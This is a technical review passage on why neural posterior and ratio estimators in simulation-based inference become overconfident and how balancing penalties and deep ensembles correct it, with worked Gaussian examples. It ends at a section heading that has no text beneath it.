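In 2026, Laplante and colleagues compared plain NPE with training methods meant to be more conservative and found that plain NPE was still overconfident on Lotka–Volterra and the full five-parameter version of SLCP. The overconfidence was worst with few training simulations but persisted with more. It was severe on CAMELS, a set of cosmological simulations, with 900 simulations for training. On two other benchmark problems, coverage averaged over five training runs was close to nominal, but in some cases it varied a lot from run to run, so a researcher who trains only one network may not get coverage close to nominal.

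Researchers often guard against overfitting by stopping training once the loss on held-out pairs no longer falls. Laplante and colleagues left this safeguard out of their main comparison to isolate the effect of the training objective, so these networks had less protection than many in practical use.

Many recent estimators use flow matching or diffusion instead of a normalizing flow. In flow matching, a network learns a velocity field that carries random noise to posterior samples, while a diffusion model learns to remove noise from a sample step by step. *GenSBI* (2026), which presents a software library for both, warns that neither training objective by itself guarantees calibrated credible intervals. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) trained a flow-matching model on 30,000 simulations per problem and tested it on 1,000 new pairs of parameters and data. Its posteriors were calibrated on most problems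 but clearly overconfident on a version of SLCP that mixes the eight informative values with 92 values of pure noise. The model learns to generate the data as well as the parameters, so it also had to learn to generate the 92 noise values, which an ordinary NPE network only receives as input. The overconfidence may therefore be due more to this design than to flow matching.

Another approach avoids training on the simulator. *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses TabPFN, a transformer already trained to make predictions from tables. The researcher supplies simulated pairs as context, and the network predicts the parameters one at a time. Because no weights are fitted to the simulations, the network cannot overfit them in the usual way. However, it can use only as many pairs as fit in its context, as *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation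 Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) points out. Its earlier training also doesn't ensure correct coverage on a new simulator, so it needs the same coverage tests as any other estimator.

Coverage can also collapse as the inference problem becomes more complex. In *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) trained two kinds of network to estimate 20 regression coefficients from datasets of 10 to 30 points. Deep Sets adds up learned features of the data points, while the Set Transformer also compares the points with one another. Each dataset's coefficient vector came from a fixed list. With five vectors on the list, the 95% intervals contained the true values 98% of the time for Deep Sets and 99.9% for the Set Transformer. With 50 vectors, coverage fell to 31.5% and 62.3%. The networks minimized the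 squared error of a point estimate, not the NPE loss, so these numbers do not carry over directly to NPE, but they show that good coverage on an easy version of a problem is weak evidence of good coverage on a harder one.

### Overfitting to a finite set of simulations

The exact NPE loss, averaged over every pair that the prior and simulator could produce, penalizes posteriors that are too narrow more than those that are too wide. In the Gaussian example, an estimator with the correct mean has a loss 0.81 above the minimum if its standard deviation is half the correct value, and 0.32 above the minimum if it is twice the correct value. Based on the exact loss, one would expect most inaccurate posteriors to be too wide.

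Training, however, minimizes the average over N simulated pairs. Laplante and colleagues give the consequence as an inequality:

E[min L_N(φ)] ≤ min E[L_N(φ)] = min L(φ)

φ stands for the network's weights, L_N is the average loss over the training pairs, and L is the exact loss. Each minimum is over φ, and E averages over the training sets the simulator could produce. For weights fixed in advance, the training average is an unbiased estimate of the exact loss, which gives the equality on the right. But the weights are chosen after the pairs are drawn, so they also fit random features of that sample. On average, the minimized training loss is therefore at or below the best loss the network could achieve on fresh data.

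The inequality concerns the loss rather than the width of the posterior, but the two are connected. The loss is the negative log density at the training parameters, so a flexible network can lower it by concentrating density around them. In the extreme case, the network memorizes the parameter for each training observation, places the mean there, and shrinks the standard deviation toward zero. The training loss then falls without limit, while the posterior for a new observation is narrow and centered in the wrong place.

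We can work out a milder case by hand. Suppose the network is trained on 100 pairs from the Gaussian example, computes the posterior mean from 50 adjustable coefficients, and reports the same standard deviation for every observation. By the standard least-squares formulas, the squared distance between the training parameters and the fitted mean averages 0.5 × (1 − 50/100) = 0.25. The standard deviation that minimizes the training loss is therefore about 0.5, the same as the overconfident estimator reports in the example.

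For new parameters that belong to the same observations, the squared distance averages 0.5 × (1 + 50/100) = 0.75. The loss is about 0.73 on the training pairs and 1.73 on the new ones, compared with 1.07 for the exact posterior. The 95% interval contains the new parameters about 74% of the time, compared with 83% in the original example, because the mean is now wrong as well.

Laplante and colleagues also found, on Lotka–Volterra with 2,048 simulations, that the training loss was well below the test loss when regularization was very weak. As they strengthened the regularization, the gap narrowed and coverage rose. This supports overfitting as a cause, although stronger regularization also widens posteriors directly.

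NRE can overfit too. A classifier that has memorized the labels of its training pairs outputs values close to 0 or 1, which imply a posterior that is too narrow.

### Treating one set of weights as exact

Some of the shortfall would remain even if the network reported the exact posterior's standard deviation. In the example with 50 coefficients, an interval of the exact posterior's width, ±1.39, around the fitted mean would contain new parameters about 89% of the time. The coefficients are fitted to only 100 pairs, and their uncertainty adds 0.25 to the exact posterior variance of 0.5. An estimator that included this uncertainty would report a standard deviation of √0.75, or 0.87, and its coverage would return to 95%.

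NPE normally does not account for uncertainty about the network's weights. Training produces one set of weights, and the researcher uses the resulting posterior as if those weights were known to be correct. Hermans and colleagues say that a single network captures only the uncertainty in the data, and suggest that this is why averaging five networks raised coverage in their tests. Delaunoy argues more generally that statistical methods should treat their own approximation error as a further source of uncertainty.

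On this view, the posterior estimated from a small simulation budget should be wider than the exact posterior. The standard deviation of 0.707 is correct for someone who knows the simulator's likelihood, but a researcher who knows the simulator only through 100 runs has reason to be less certain. An interval based on 0.87 reflects that added uncertainty.

### How later rounds can reinforce an early mistake

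Sequential methods draw each round's parameters from the previous round's approximate posterior, so an estimate that is too narrow also restricts the simulations used to train the next network.

Suppose the observation in the Gaussian example is x = 2. The exact posterior then has mean 1 and puts 4.5% of its probability on parameters above 2.2. If the first round's estimate has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, only 0.8% of the second round's draws will be above 2.2. Hermans and colleagues used ten rounds, so a budget of 1,024 simulations allows about 102 per round. On average, fewer than one of those would use a parameter above 2.2, compared with between four and five if the parameters were drawn from the exact posterior.

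The second network then has almost no examples of large parameters that produce data near x = 2. Sequential NPE's correction does not help, because it can only reweight simulations that exist. If every round narrowed the posterior by the same proportion as the first, the standard deviation would fall from 0.5 to 0.35, then 0.25, and the coverage of the 95% interval would fall from 83% to 67%, then 51%.

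This is a worst case, because many sequential methods keep the simulations from earlier rounds, including the first draws from the prior, and these counteract the narrowing. Hermans and colleagues propose the feedback only as a possible explanation. It fits their finding that sequential methods were more overconfident than amortized ones, but their benchmark does not separate it from the other effects of a small simulation budget.

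### Why more informative data need more simulations

An error of fixed size in the network's estimate reduces coverage more when the data are more informative. Suppose the estimated posterior mean in the Gaussian example is off by 0.1 and the standard deviation is correct. With one observation, the error is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.707, and the 95% interval has 94.8% coverage. With 100 independent observations of the same parameter, the exact standard deviation is about 0.1, so the same error shifts the interval by about one standard deviation and coverage falls to 83%.

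*The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation* (Frazier, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result about how accurate the network must be. Given summary statistics of n observed data points, the exact posterior typically narrows in proportion to 1/√n. The network learns an approximation to this posterior from N simulated datasets. Its error γ_N is defined so that the expected KL divergence from the exact posterior, at the value around which the observed summaries settle, is at most γ_N². The paper shows that the network's posterior concentrates within roughly 1/√n + γ_N of the right parameter, so γ_N must be no larger than about 1/√n for the network to be as precise as the exact posterior.

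The number of simulations this takes depends on the smoothness β of the posterior density, which is roughly the number of times it can be differentiated. Frazier and colleagues assume that the network learns at the best rate possible for densities of that smoothness, which apart from logarithmic factors is

γ_N ≈ N^(−β/(2β + d_θ + d_s))

Setting this equal to 1/√n and solving for N gives the requirement, again up to a logarithmic factor:

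N ≳ n^((2β + d_θ + d_s)/(2β))

The exponent is always greater than 1, so the number of simulations has to grow faster than the number of data points. The exponent also increases with the number of parameters and summaries. For five parameters, ten summaries, β = 10 and 1,000 data points, the exponent is 1.75 and N is about 178,000 simulations. Frazier and colleagues contrast this with the few thousand that many applications use.

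The figure of 178,000 is only a rough guide. It leaves out an unknown constant and the logarithmic factor, which would raise it to about 1.2 million. It is also very sensitive to β, which nobody knows in a real problem. The formula gives about 32,000 simulations with β = 15 and more than 100 trillion with β = 2. The rule about growth is more useful than any particular number because it shows that a budget that was sufficient for 100 data points may be too small for 1,000.

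The proof also assumes that the summaries settle around their expected values as n grows, with few extreme outliers, and that the simulator can reproduce the observed summaries for some parameter value. The prior must put enough probability near that value, and the posterior must change smoothly with the summaries. The assumption about the learning rate is the hardest to justify. Frazier and colleagues know of no theorem showing that the neural networks used for NPE achieve the assumed rate, and defend it by pointing to how well these networks perform. The NPE posterior is calibrated in the limit if all the assumptions hold, the exact posterior is approximately normal and calibrated for large n, and γ_N shrinks faster than 1/√n.

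Li and Tang (2026), in *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-asymptotic Guarantees*, study networks that learn the summaries as well as the posterior. For two broad classes of independent data, they prove that the number of simulations needed for an error of 1/n, where n is the size of the dataset, grows only as a power of n. General theory would predict that the error worsens rapidly as n grows, because the network takes the whole dataset as input. Their error measure is an average distance between distributions, so the theorem does not directly guarantee coverage.

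A cosmology example fits the general pattern. *Benchmarking Exact, GP-Emulated, and Simulation-Based Inference for Late-Time Cosmology* (2026) compared simulation-based posteriors with exact ones from MCMC. For one combination of datasets, about 30,000 simulations brought the two within 0.3 standard deviations of each other. Adding a supernova catalog made the data more informative, and it then took 50,000 to 100,000 simulations just to keep the bias in the universe's estimated expansion rate to about one standard deviation.

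### When too few simulations make posteriors too wide

None of these theorems predicts whether the intervals will be too wide or too narrow. In Frazier and colleagues' own experiments, too few simulations often made them too wide. One experiment estimated the rate at which microscopic flaws occur in steel, using 1,000 data points. With 1,000 simulations, the 80% intervals contained the true rate in 97 of 100 repeated datasets. They contained it in 84 with about 32,000 simulations and in 80 with a million.

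Homer, Friedrich and Gruen (2024), in *Simulation-based inference has its own Dodelson-Schneider effect*, found the same direction of error in a setting where they could calculate the exact posterior. In conventional cosmological analyses, researchers often estimate the noise covariance from a limited number of simulations. Errors in that estimate shift the posterior, but its reported width does not reflect the extra scatter. Homer and colleagues tested whether neural estimators have the same defect, using simulated measurements of how gravity distorts the images of galaxies. With few simulations, the neural posteriors scattered more but were also wider, and the 68% and 95% regions had acceptable coverage for every number of simulations tested.

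A small simulation budget therefore does not always cause overconfidence. The results probably differ partly because the problems differ in difficulty. Homer and colleagues used normally distributed data whose mean depends linearly on the parameters, and compressed the data before estimating the posterior, whereas the SLCP posterior can have several separate peaks. The length of training probably matters too. A network that stops training early may not have learned to use all the information in the data, which leaves its posterior closer to the prior, while a flexible network that trains too long starts to memorize the training data. Researchers have to measure coverage because they cannot tell in advance which error will be larger.

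Even a large simulation budget may produce few training examples near an unusual observation. In the Gaussian example, only about 0.5% of simulated observations are more than 4 away from zero, so a training set of 1,024 pairs contains about five of them. Frazier and colleagues warn that NPE has to extrapolate in such cases. Rare observations also contribute little to expected coverage, so the standard test may not reveal the error. A researcher with an unusual observation should use a local test or add simulations that resemble it.

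### Telling overfitting from too little capacity

A network can also be inaccurate because it is too simple to represent how the posterior depends on the data. More simulations will not fix this, and a larger network will make overfitting worse if that is the real problem, so choosing a remedy requires knowing which problem the network has.

The first check is to compare the loss on training pairs with the loss on held-out pairs. In the example with 50 coefficients, these were 0.73 and 1.73, a clear sign of overfitting. A network that could only return the same normal distribution for every observation would do best by returning the prior, with a loss of about 1.42 on both sets of pairs. Those losses agree but are far above the 1.07 that a better network could reach.

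Coverage on the training pairs can also help reveal overfitting when compared with coverage on new pairs, but it is not evidence that an estimator works. Consider a network that outputs normal posteriors and whose training can scale all their standard deviations up or down together. At the minimum of the training loss, the parameter's squared distance from the posterior mean, divided by the posterior variance, averages exactly 1 over the training pairs. In the overfitted example, this ratio averages 1 on the training pairs and 3 on new ones. For the network that returns the prior, it averages about 1 on both.

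The same calculation suggests that too little capacity seldom makes NPE overconfident on average if training gets close to the minimum loss. It is more likely to produce errors in both directions. For example, a network that must report the same standard deviation for every observation will give posteriors that are too narrow where the exact posterior is wide and too wide where it is narrow.

| Check | Overfitting | Too little capacity |
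|---|---|---|
| Training and held-out loss | Training loss is much lower | Similar, and both higher than a larger network achieves |
| Coverage on training and fresh pairs | Lower on fresh pairs | Similar on both |
| Adding simulations | Held-out loss falls | Held-out loss hardly changes |
| Enlarging the network | Held-out loss stays the same or rises | Both losses fall |

These checks require training the network more than once, but the researcher can reuse the same simulations. The researcher can start by training on a quarter, a half and all of the available pairs, then plot the held-out loss against the number of pairs. Shreshtth and colleagues did this for their two networks with between 5 and 400 training datasets. Deep Sets' error dropped quickly but hardly improved after 30 to 50 datasets, which they attribute to limited capacity. The Set Transformer did worse with little data but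 kept improving, and by 300 datasets its error was much lower than that of Deep Sets. A researcher who compared the networks on only 30 datasets might have chosen the wrong one for a larger training set.

Such a curve can also help in planning how many simulations to run. *How many simulations do we need for simulation-based inference in cosmology?* (2025) fitted a power law to the test loss from an existing set of simulations and predicted how many would be needed to extract all the information that the power spectrum contains about five cosmological parameters. A new, much larger set confirmed the prediction of about 4,000. That number applies to that network and that summary of the data, and richer data would probably need more. A flat curve shows only that more simulations will not improve this network's loss. The network's coverage may still be too low, so coverage needs a separate test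 on fresh pairs.

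## Balancing the classifier during training

Running more simulations often reduces overconfidence, but may be impractical when the simulator is slow. *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation* (Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues, 2022) introduced balanced neural ratio estimation (BNRE), which adds a penalty to the NRE loss to push the classifier away from overconfident outputs. BNRE takes a few extra lines of code and almost no extra computation. Later work extended it to NPE.

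### The balance condition

In the NRE training set, the pairs with label 1 are joint pairs and those with label 0 are shuffled pairs. The classifier d(θ, x) is balanced if its average output on joint pairs and its average output on shuffled pairs add up to one:

E_joint[d] + E_shuffled[d] = 1

The exact classifier, written d* here, always meets this condition. Its output is

d* = p(θ, x) / [p(θ, x) + p(θ)p(x)]

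and the sum of its two averages is the integral of [p(θ, x) + p(θ)p(x)] d*. The bracket cancels the denominator of d*, which leaves the integral of p(θ, x). That integral is 1 because p(θ, x) is a probability density.

The condition can be checked in an example where the parameter is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the observation equals the parameter 80% of the time. The exact posterior probability is 0.8 for the observed value, which is 1.6 times its prior probability, and 0.2 for the other value, which is 0.4 times its prior probability. The exact classifier therefore outputs 1.6/2.6 = 0.615 when the parameter and observation match and 0.4/1.4 = 0.286 when they differ. Joint pairs match 80% of the time, so the average output on them is 0.549. Shuffled pairs match half the time, so their average is 0.451, and the two averages sum to 1 as the condition requires.

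If an estimator gives the observed value 95% probability, its classifier outputs 0.655 for a match and 0.091 for a mismatch. The output for a match is only slightly above the exact value, but the output for a mismatch is less than a third of the exact value, so the sum drops to 0.915. An estimator that gives the observed value only 60% has a sum of 1.020. The prior gives both values 50%, so its classifier outputs 0.5 for every pair and its sum is exactly 1.

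### The penalized loss

BNRE adds the squared departure from balance to the usual cross-entropy loss L:

L_b = L + λ (E_joint[d] + E_shuffled[d] − 1)²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Delaunoy and colleagues use 100 by default. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of pairs, half of them joint and half shuffled. The experiments used batches of 256.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss on the batch.
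3. Average the classifier's output over each half, add the two averages, subtract 1, square the result and multiply it by λ.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the total.

The table gives the result for the two-valued example, with averages over all possible pairs.

| Probability given to the observed value | Sum of averages | Penalty at strength 100 | Cross-entropy loss | Penalized loss |
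|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (prior) | 1.000 | 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| 60% | 1.020 | 0.04 | 1.335 | 1.376 |
| 80% (exact posterior) | 1.000 | 0 | 1.285 | 1.285 |
| 95% | 0.915 | 0.72 | 1.398 | 2.114 |

The estimator that gives 95% does about as well as the prior without the penalty, but far worse with it. The exact posterior still has the lowest loss, so the penalty does not change what the network should learn from unlimited simulations.

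The penalty favors conservative estimators because it is lopsided. It never exceeds 0.053 between 50% and 80%, but above 80% it rises steeply, reaching 1.78 for an estimator that is certain. The same pattern appears in the Gaussian example, where the estimator that reports a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.707 has a sum of about 0.93 and a penalty of 0.47, while the one that reports 1 has a penalty below 0.01.

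One weakness is that the penalty uses the training pairs. A network that has memorized them outputs 1 on every joint pair and 0 on every shuffled pair, so its sum is 1 and its penalty is zero. On fresh joint pairs, the same network would often output values near 0, so the sum would fall well below 1. The sum is therefore worth computing on held-out pairs as well.

### What the theorems prove

Delaunoy and colleagues prove two inequalities for any balanced classifier:

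E_joint[d*/d] ≥ 1

E_shuffled[(1 − d*)/(1 − d)] ≥ 1

The proof of the first result starts from the function [p(θ, x) + p(θ)p(x)] d, which is a probability density because it is never negative and the balance condition makes it integrate to 1. The KL divergence of this density from p(θ, x) cannot be negative. Since p(θ, x) equals the same bracket times d*, the brackets cancel and the divergence is E_joint[log(d*/d)]. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so log E_joint[d*/d] is also at least zero, and therefore E_joint[d*/d] ≥ 1. The second proof is the same with 1 − d in place of d.

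The first inequality suggests that a balanced classifier tends to output a lower number than the exact classifier for joint pairs, whose correct label is 1. The second suggests that it tends to output a higher number for shuffled pairs, whose correct label is 0. In both cases the balanced classifier is less confident.

Delaunoy and colleagues then consider the case where this holds at every point, not just on average. The approximation would be lower than the exact posterior where the exact posterior is above the prior, and higher where it is below the prior. It would then lie between the prior and the exact posterior, so it could not be overconfident.

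### Why a balanced estimator can still be overconfident

The inequalities hold only on average, and Delaunoy and colleagues say that these inequalities guarantee nothing about a single inference. In his thesis, Delaunoy adds that the inequalities are not statements about coverage, and that averaging ratios is not the same as taking the ratio of averages.

The estimator that gives the observed value 95% easily satisfies the first inequality, with an average d*/d of 1.38 over joint pairs, although it is neither balanced nor conservative. On the 80% of joint pairs that match, its output is higher than the exact one. On the other 20%, the exact output is about three times as high as its own, and these large ratios raise the average above 1. The estimator fails only the second inequality, where its average is 0.95.

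A small change to the example gives an estimator that is balanced but still overconfident. Suppose each observation also has a colored tag unrelated to the parameter, and one tag in seven is red. The estimator assigns the observed value a probability of 99% if the tag is red and 60% otherwise. The sum is 0.877 for red tags and 1.020 for the rest. The average over all tags is 0.9998, so the penalty is practically zero.

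For a red tag, the 99% credible region contains only the observed value, and its local coverage is 80%. For any other tag, the region must contain both values, so it never misses. Expected coverage is 97.1%, so the region misses 2.9% of the time, almost three times the nominal 1%. Balance therefore guarantees neither local nor expected coverage. The cross-entropy loss discourages such an estimator with or without the penalty.

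### Results on six simulators

The evidence for BNRE is therefore experimental. Delaunoy and colleagues compared it with ordinary NRE on six of the seven simulators in the benchmark by Hermans and colleagues, omitting stellar streams. They kept the benchmark's budgets, nominal levels and number of networks per budget, but trained each network for 500 passes through the data instead of 100 and tested coverage on 10,000 fresh pairs.

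NRE was again often overconfident, whereas BNRE, with a balancing strength of 100, was conservative on all six simulators at every simulation budget. Both methods moved toward exact coverage as the budget grew, with NRE approaching it sometimes from above and sometimes from below. These results are averages over five networks, so some individual networks may have been overconfident even where the average was not.

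BNRE gives up some information in return. At small simulation budgets, its average log density at the true parameter was lower than NRE's, though still above the prior's, and the gap with NRE closed as simulations were added. Delaunoy and colleagues also found that BNRE's posteriors were at least as wide as NRE's on every simulator. On Weinberg, the particle physics problem, the means of BNRE's posteriors also had a slightly larger squared distance from the true parameters at small budgets, so balancing can shift a posterior's center as well as widen it.

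Since all six problems have few parameters, Delaunoy and colleagues list performance in high dimensions as an open question.

### How strong the penalty should be

The penalty is zero for the exact classifier, so in principle λ could be arbitrarily large. Delaunoy and colleagues tested this in practice by training BNRE on Weinberg with 1,024 simulations and values of λ from 1 to 32,768. When λ was small, the posteriors were overconfident and off-center. Coverage became conservative at a λ of about 25. Above that, the posteriors kept widening, and from about 1,000 they collapsed to the prior.

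The collapse comes from noise in the batches. Each training step computes the sum from a few hundred pairs, so even the exact classifier's sum is seldom exactly 1. A classifier that outputs one half for every pair returns the prior, and it is never penalized because its sum is always 1. In the two-valued example with batches of 256, the exact classifier's average penalty is 0.035 at a strength of 100, which is too small to matter. At a strength of 1,000, the penalty is 0.35 and the total loss is 1.63. The prior's loss is still 1.386, so training favors an estimator that ignores the data. Larger batches would reduce the noise and allow a stronger penalty.

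Delaunoy and colleagues advise starting with a small strength and raising it until the estimator becomes conservative. Anyone who copies the default should check how their code scales the cross-entropy. The published algorithm averages it over all pairs in the batch, which makes it half as large as in the formula for L_b. A strength of 100 in the algorithm therefore corresponds to 200 in the formula.

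*Reliable Parameter Inference for the Epoch of Reionization using Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation* (2025) studies the period when light from early stars and galaxies ionized the hydrogen between them. It reports that tuning the strength of the balancing penalty can make BNRE nearly satisfy coverage tests. This is sensible as long as the final coverage test uses pairs that were not used for tuning.

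### Balancing NPE and contrastive ratio estimation

NRE is much less common in applications than NPE, so a remedy limited to NRE would help few people. Delaunoy, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Simulation-based Inference for Conservative Posteriors*, extended the penalty to any method that gives a posterior density. The penalty acts on the implied classifier of the density q(θ | x):

d = [q(θ | x)/p(θ)] / [1 + q(θ | x)/p(θ)]

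Balanced NPE adds a penalty to the usual NPE loss, equal to λ times the square of this classifier's deviation from balance. The exact posterior minimizes both terms, so it still minimizes the total loss.

They did the same for contrastive neural ratio estimation, a version of NRE in which the network receives one observation with several candidate parameters and has to identify which, if any, produced it. The experiments used five candidates. The network's output for a single candidate estimates the log ratio of likelihood to evidence, so the two-class penalty applies to it directly.

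The same paper shows that the penalty is a chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Half of all training pairs have label 1. Let m be the classifier's average output over all pairs, which is half the sum in the balance condition and also the share of pairs to which the classifier in effect assigns label 1. The chi-squared divergence between the true and the assigned shares is

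(m − ½)²/½ + ((1 − m) − ½)²/½ = (2m − 1)²

which is exactly the squared departure from balance. The estimator that gives the observed value 95% assigns label 1 to 46% of pairs instead of 50%. Balancing therefore requires the classifier to get one overall frequency right, which is a weak demand on a function of many variables.

The ordinary NRE loss already includes a similar penalty. Delaunoy, Miller and colleagues split the loss above its minimum into error in the overall label frequencies and all other error. For the 95% estimator, the first part is only about 6% of the total, so correcting it would lower the ordinary loss only slightly. The balancing penalty gives this error much more weight.

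### Where balanced estimators remained overconfident

Delaunoy, Miller and colleagues tested the balanced versions of NPE, NRE and contrastive NRE on five simulators, again with five networks per budget and a balancing strength of 100. On SLCP, Weinberg, Spatial SIR and Lotka–Volterra, balancing tended to make the estimators conservative. The loss of information at small budgets mostly disappeared at larger ones.

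The exception was Two Moons, an artificial two-parameter problem whose posterior consists of two separate crescents. Every method was overconfident there, with or without balancing. Balancing widened the posteriors at small budgets, but not enough to correct the overconfidence.

The paper does not explain the exception, but rewriting the balance condition suggests a possible reason. For a normalized posterior, the formula for d gives p(θ)d = q(θ | x)(1 − d). The average of d over shuffled pairs therefore equals the average of 1 − d over parameters drawn from the estimator's own posterior, and the condition becomes

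E_q[1 − d] = E_joint[1 − d]

The quantity 1 − d is close to 1 where q is far below the prior and close to 0 where q is far above it. When an estimator is overconfident, the true parameters fall in low-density regions more often than its own samples do, so the right-hand side is larger and the sum falls below 1. But if the data are very informative, q is far above the prior almost everywhere the true parameter is likely to fall. The true parameter can then lie well outside the 95% region while 1 − d is still near 0, so the penalty barely changes.

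The effect can be large. For example, a normal posterior might have a reported standard deviation that is 29% too small, as in the Gaussian example, but with a uniform prior. If the prior is 100 times as wide as the exact standard deviation, the sum is 0.95 and the penalty at strength 100 is 0.25. If it is 10,000 times as wide, the sum is 0.995 and the penalty is 0.003. The 95% interval has 83% coverage in both cases. The crescents in Two Moons fill only a small part of the prior's range, so a weak penalty may be part of the problem there. If so, a stronger penalty or a narrower prior might help, but the experiments kept the strength at 100.

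### Starting a normalizing flow at the prior

On SLCP and Weinberg with small simulation budgets, balanced NPE with normalizing flows often failed to become balanced, while the two ratio methods succeeded. Delaunoy, Miller and colleagues suspect this is because a ratio method multiplies its output by the known prior, whereas a flow has to learn the whole posterior density, including the part that comes from the prior.

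Their remedy is to start training with a flow close to the prior, because the prior is balanced. The researchers initialized the flow's transformations close to the identity and added a fixed final step that maps the normal distribution to the uniform prior. Setting all the weights of the network that controls the transformations to zero would give the identity exactly, but would make gradient descent less effective. They therefore set the biases to zero and divided the usual random starting weights by five.

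A simpler option is to feed the flow samples from the prior instead of normal noise. This sometimes performed worse in the reported trials, possibly because flows work better with normal noise than with uniform noise.

The new starting point brought the flows closer to balance, and they still learned from the data when given enough simulations. The fixed final step also prevents leakage, in which a flow puts probability on parameter values that the prior rules out. Leakage matters most for sequential methods because they would then run simulations at those values.

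### Where balancing does not apply

Some estimators cannot use the penalty. Diffusion models and other score-based methods may provide posterior samples but not the density needed to compute d. Other methods learn the likelihood, or the ratio only up to an unknown factor. For these, even a perfectly trained network need not be balanced, so the penalty could push it away from the right answer.

Delaunoy reports that enforcing the balancing condition through a penalty can also fail when very few simulations are available. He separated the uncertainty in the posteriors into a part present in each network's own posterior and a part that comes from not knowing the right weights. Balanced NPE increased the first part and did not account for the second. If the posterior should be wider because the weights are uncertain, balancing can compensate by widening it, but it does not measure the uncertainty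 about the weights.

Balancing takes less compute than penalizing coverage itself, but it is less direct. It is a reasonable default for a researcher who already uses NRE or a normalizing flow and has at least a thousand or so simulations, provided that they then test coverage on fresh pairs. Few have adopted it so far. Delaunoy observes that most applied papers that report overconfidence do not change their algorithm.

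## Averaging over several networks or over network weights

Balancing does not measure uncertainty about the network's weights. A researcher can account for this uncertainty by averaging the posteriors of several networks that fit the simulations about equally well. If the networks disagree, the average is wider than the individual posteriors. A deep ensemble consists of copies of the same network, each trained from different random starting weights. A Bayesian neural network instead averages over a probability distribution of weights.

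### Why the average is wider than its members

Suppose M networks give the posteriors q₁ to q_M for the same observation. The ensemble's posterior is their average:

q̄(θ | x) = [q₁(θ | x) + ... + q_M(θ | x)] / M

To draw a sample from the averaged posterior, the researcher picks an ensemble member at random and samples from its posterior. With NRE, Hermans and colleagues average the members' likelihood-to-evidence ratios, which is equivalent to averaging their posteriors because each posterior is a ratio multiplied by the same prior.

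Let member m have mean μ_m and variance σ_m². The average of θ² under q̄ is then the average of σ_m² + μ_m². Subtracting the square of the ensemble's mean μ̄ gives

variance of q̄ = average of σ_m² + average of (μ_m − μ̄)²

which is the members' average variance plus the variance of their means.

In the Gaussian example, suppose each network reports a standard deviation of 0.5, and its mean differs from the exact mean x/2 by a random error that also has a standard deviation of 0.5. The true parameter's squared distance from the network's mean averages 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so a single network's 95% interval has about 74% coverage. In a very large ensemble with independent errors, the networks' means average to x/2, and the ensemble's variance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the errors are normal, the ensemble's posterior is the exact posterior, and its 95% interval has 95% coverage.

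A small ensemble gets most of this benefit, but only if the members' errors are independent.

| Networks averaged | Average variance of the posterior | Average squared distance of the parameter from its mean | Coverage of the 95% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 74% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 91% |
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 93% |
| Very many | 0.5 | 0.5 | 95% |
| Very many, half of the error variance shared | 0.375 | 0.625 | 87% |
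| Very many, all of the error shared | 0.25 | 0.75 | 74% |

Averaging the densities rather than their logarithms matters for coverage. Averaging the log densities and rescaling the result gives a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, however much the means differ, and its coverage in this example is at most 83%.

Averaging the members' densities also never gives a higher NPE loss than the average of the members' losses, because the negative logarithm is convex. Here the loss falls from 1.73 for a single network to 1.07 for a very large ensemble.

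### Errors that all members share

The variance formula adds width only where members disagree, so an error that every member makes does not widen the ensemble. In the extreme case where every member is a copy of the estimator that always reports the correct mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging any number of them leaves coverage at 83%.

Networks trained on the same simulations are likely to share some of their errors. The earlier network, which fits 50 coefficients to 100 simulated pairs and reports a standard deviation of about 0.5, has 74% coverage (first row of the table). Least squares has only one solution here, so retraining on the same 100 pairs gives the same coefficients each time, and an ensemble of the retrained networks still has 74% coverage. Ordinary neural networks end up with different weights when retrained, which is why ensembles help in practice, but those differences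 need not reflect the error caused by having only 100 pairs.

Training each member on its own simulations would make the errors independent, but it would split the simulation budget. An ensemble of five networks trained on 100 pairs each would have about 91% coverage, while one network trained on all 500 pairs would have about 92%.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, measured this shortfall on a regression problem with one input. They compared a deep ensemble of 10 networks with 200 reference networks, trained on 20 fresh datasets with 10 random starts each. The ensemble captured the variation due to random starts but missed the variation between datasets. Ensembles trained on resampled versions of one dataset also underestimated the total.

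In the same experiment, regularization kept the networks from following a rapidly changing part of the true function. Their curves were wrong in similar ways, so the spread between them was small where the error was large. However, each network's noise estimate was also too high there, because it included the network's errors on the training data. The same effect should partly protect an NPE network against underfitting, since errors on the training pairs widen its posterior. It doesn't help with overfitting, because those errors don't show up on the training pairs.

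### Ensembles of five in the benchmark

Hermans and colleagues tested ensembles of five NPE or NRE networks on all seven simulators in their benchmark. The ensembles consistently had higher expected coverage than the average individual network, but some remained overconfident.

Hermans and colleagues also tried bagging, which trains each ensemble member on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training pairs. Bagging did not reliably raise coverage above that of a single network, even though one would expect it to capture some of the uncertainty from the choice of simulations. They suggest that each member had too little distinct data. A resampled set of 100 pairs contains only about 63 distinct pairs, so a network with 50 coefficients would overfit it even more than the original set.

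Coverage rose with the number of members for both kinds of ensemble, but Hermans and colleagues tested this only for NRE on SLCP. They add that researchers need to better understand why ensembles help before developing the approach further.

An ensemble of five takes about five times as much training as a single network but no additional simulations, so it is a good option when the simulator is slow. A researcher who trains several networks to compare settings may already have the members of an ensemble. If the networks differ in quality, they can be weighted unequally. *Simulation-Based Stacking* (2023) develops five ways to combine several approximate posteriors, with a guarantee of consistency. It gives an example in which four training runs produced different kinds of miscalibration for the same parameter, including bias, overconfidence and excess width.

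### Disagreement as a warning

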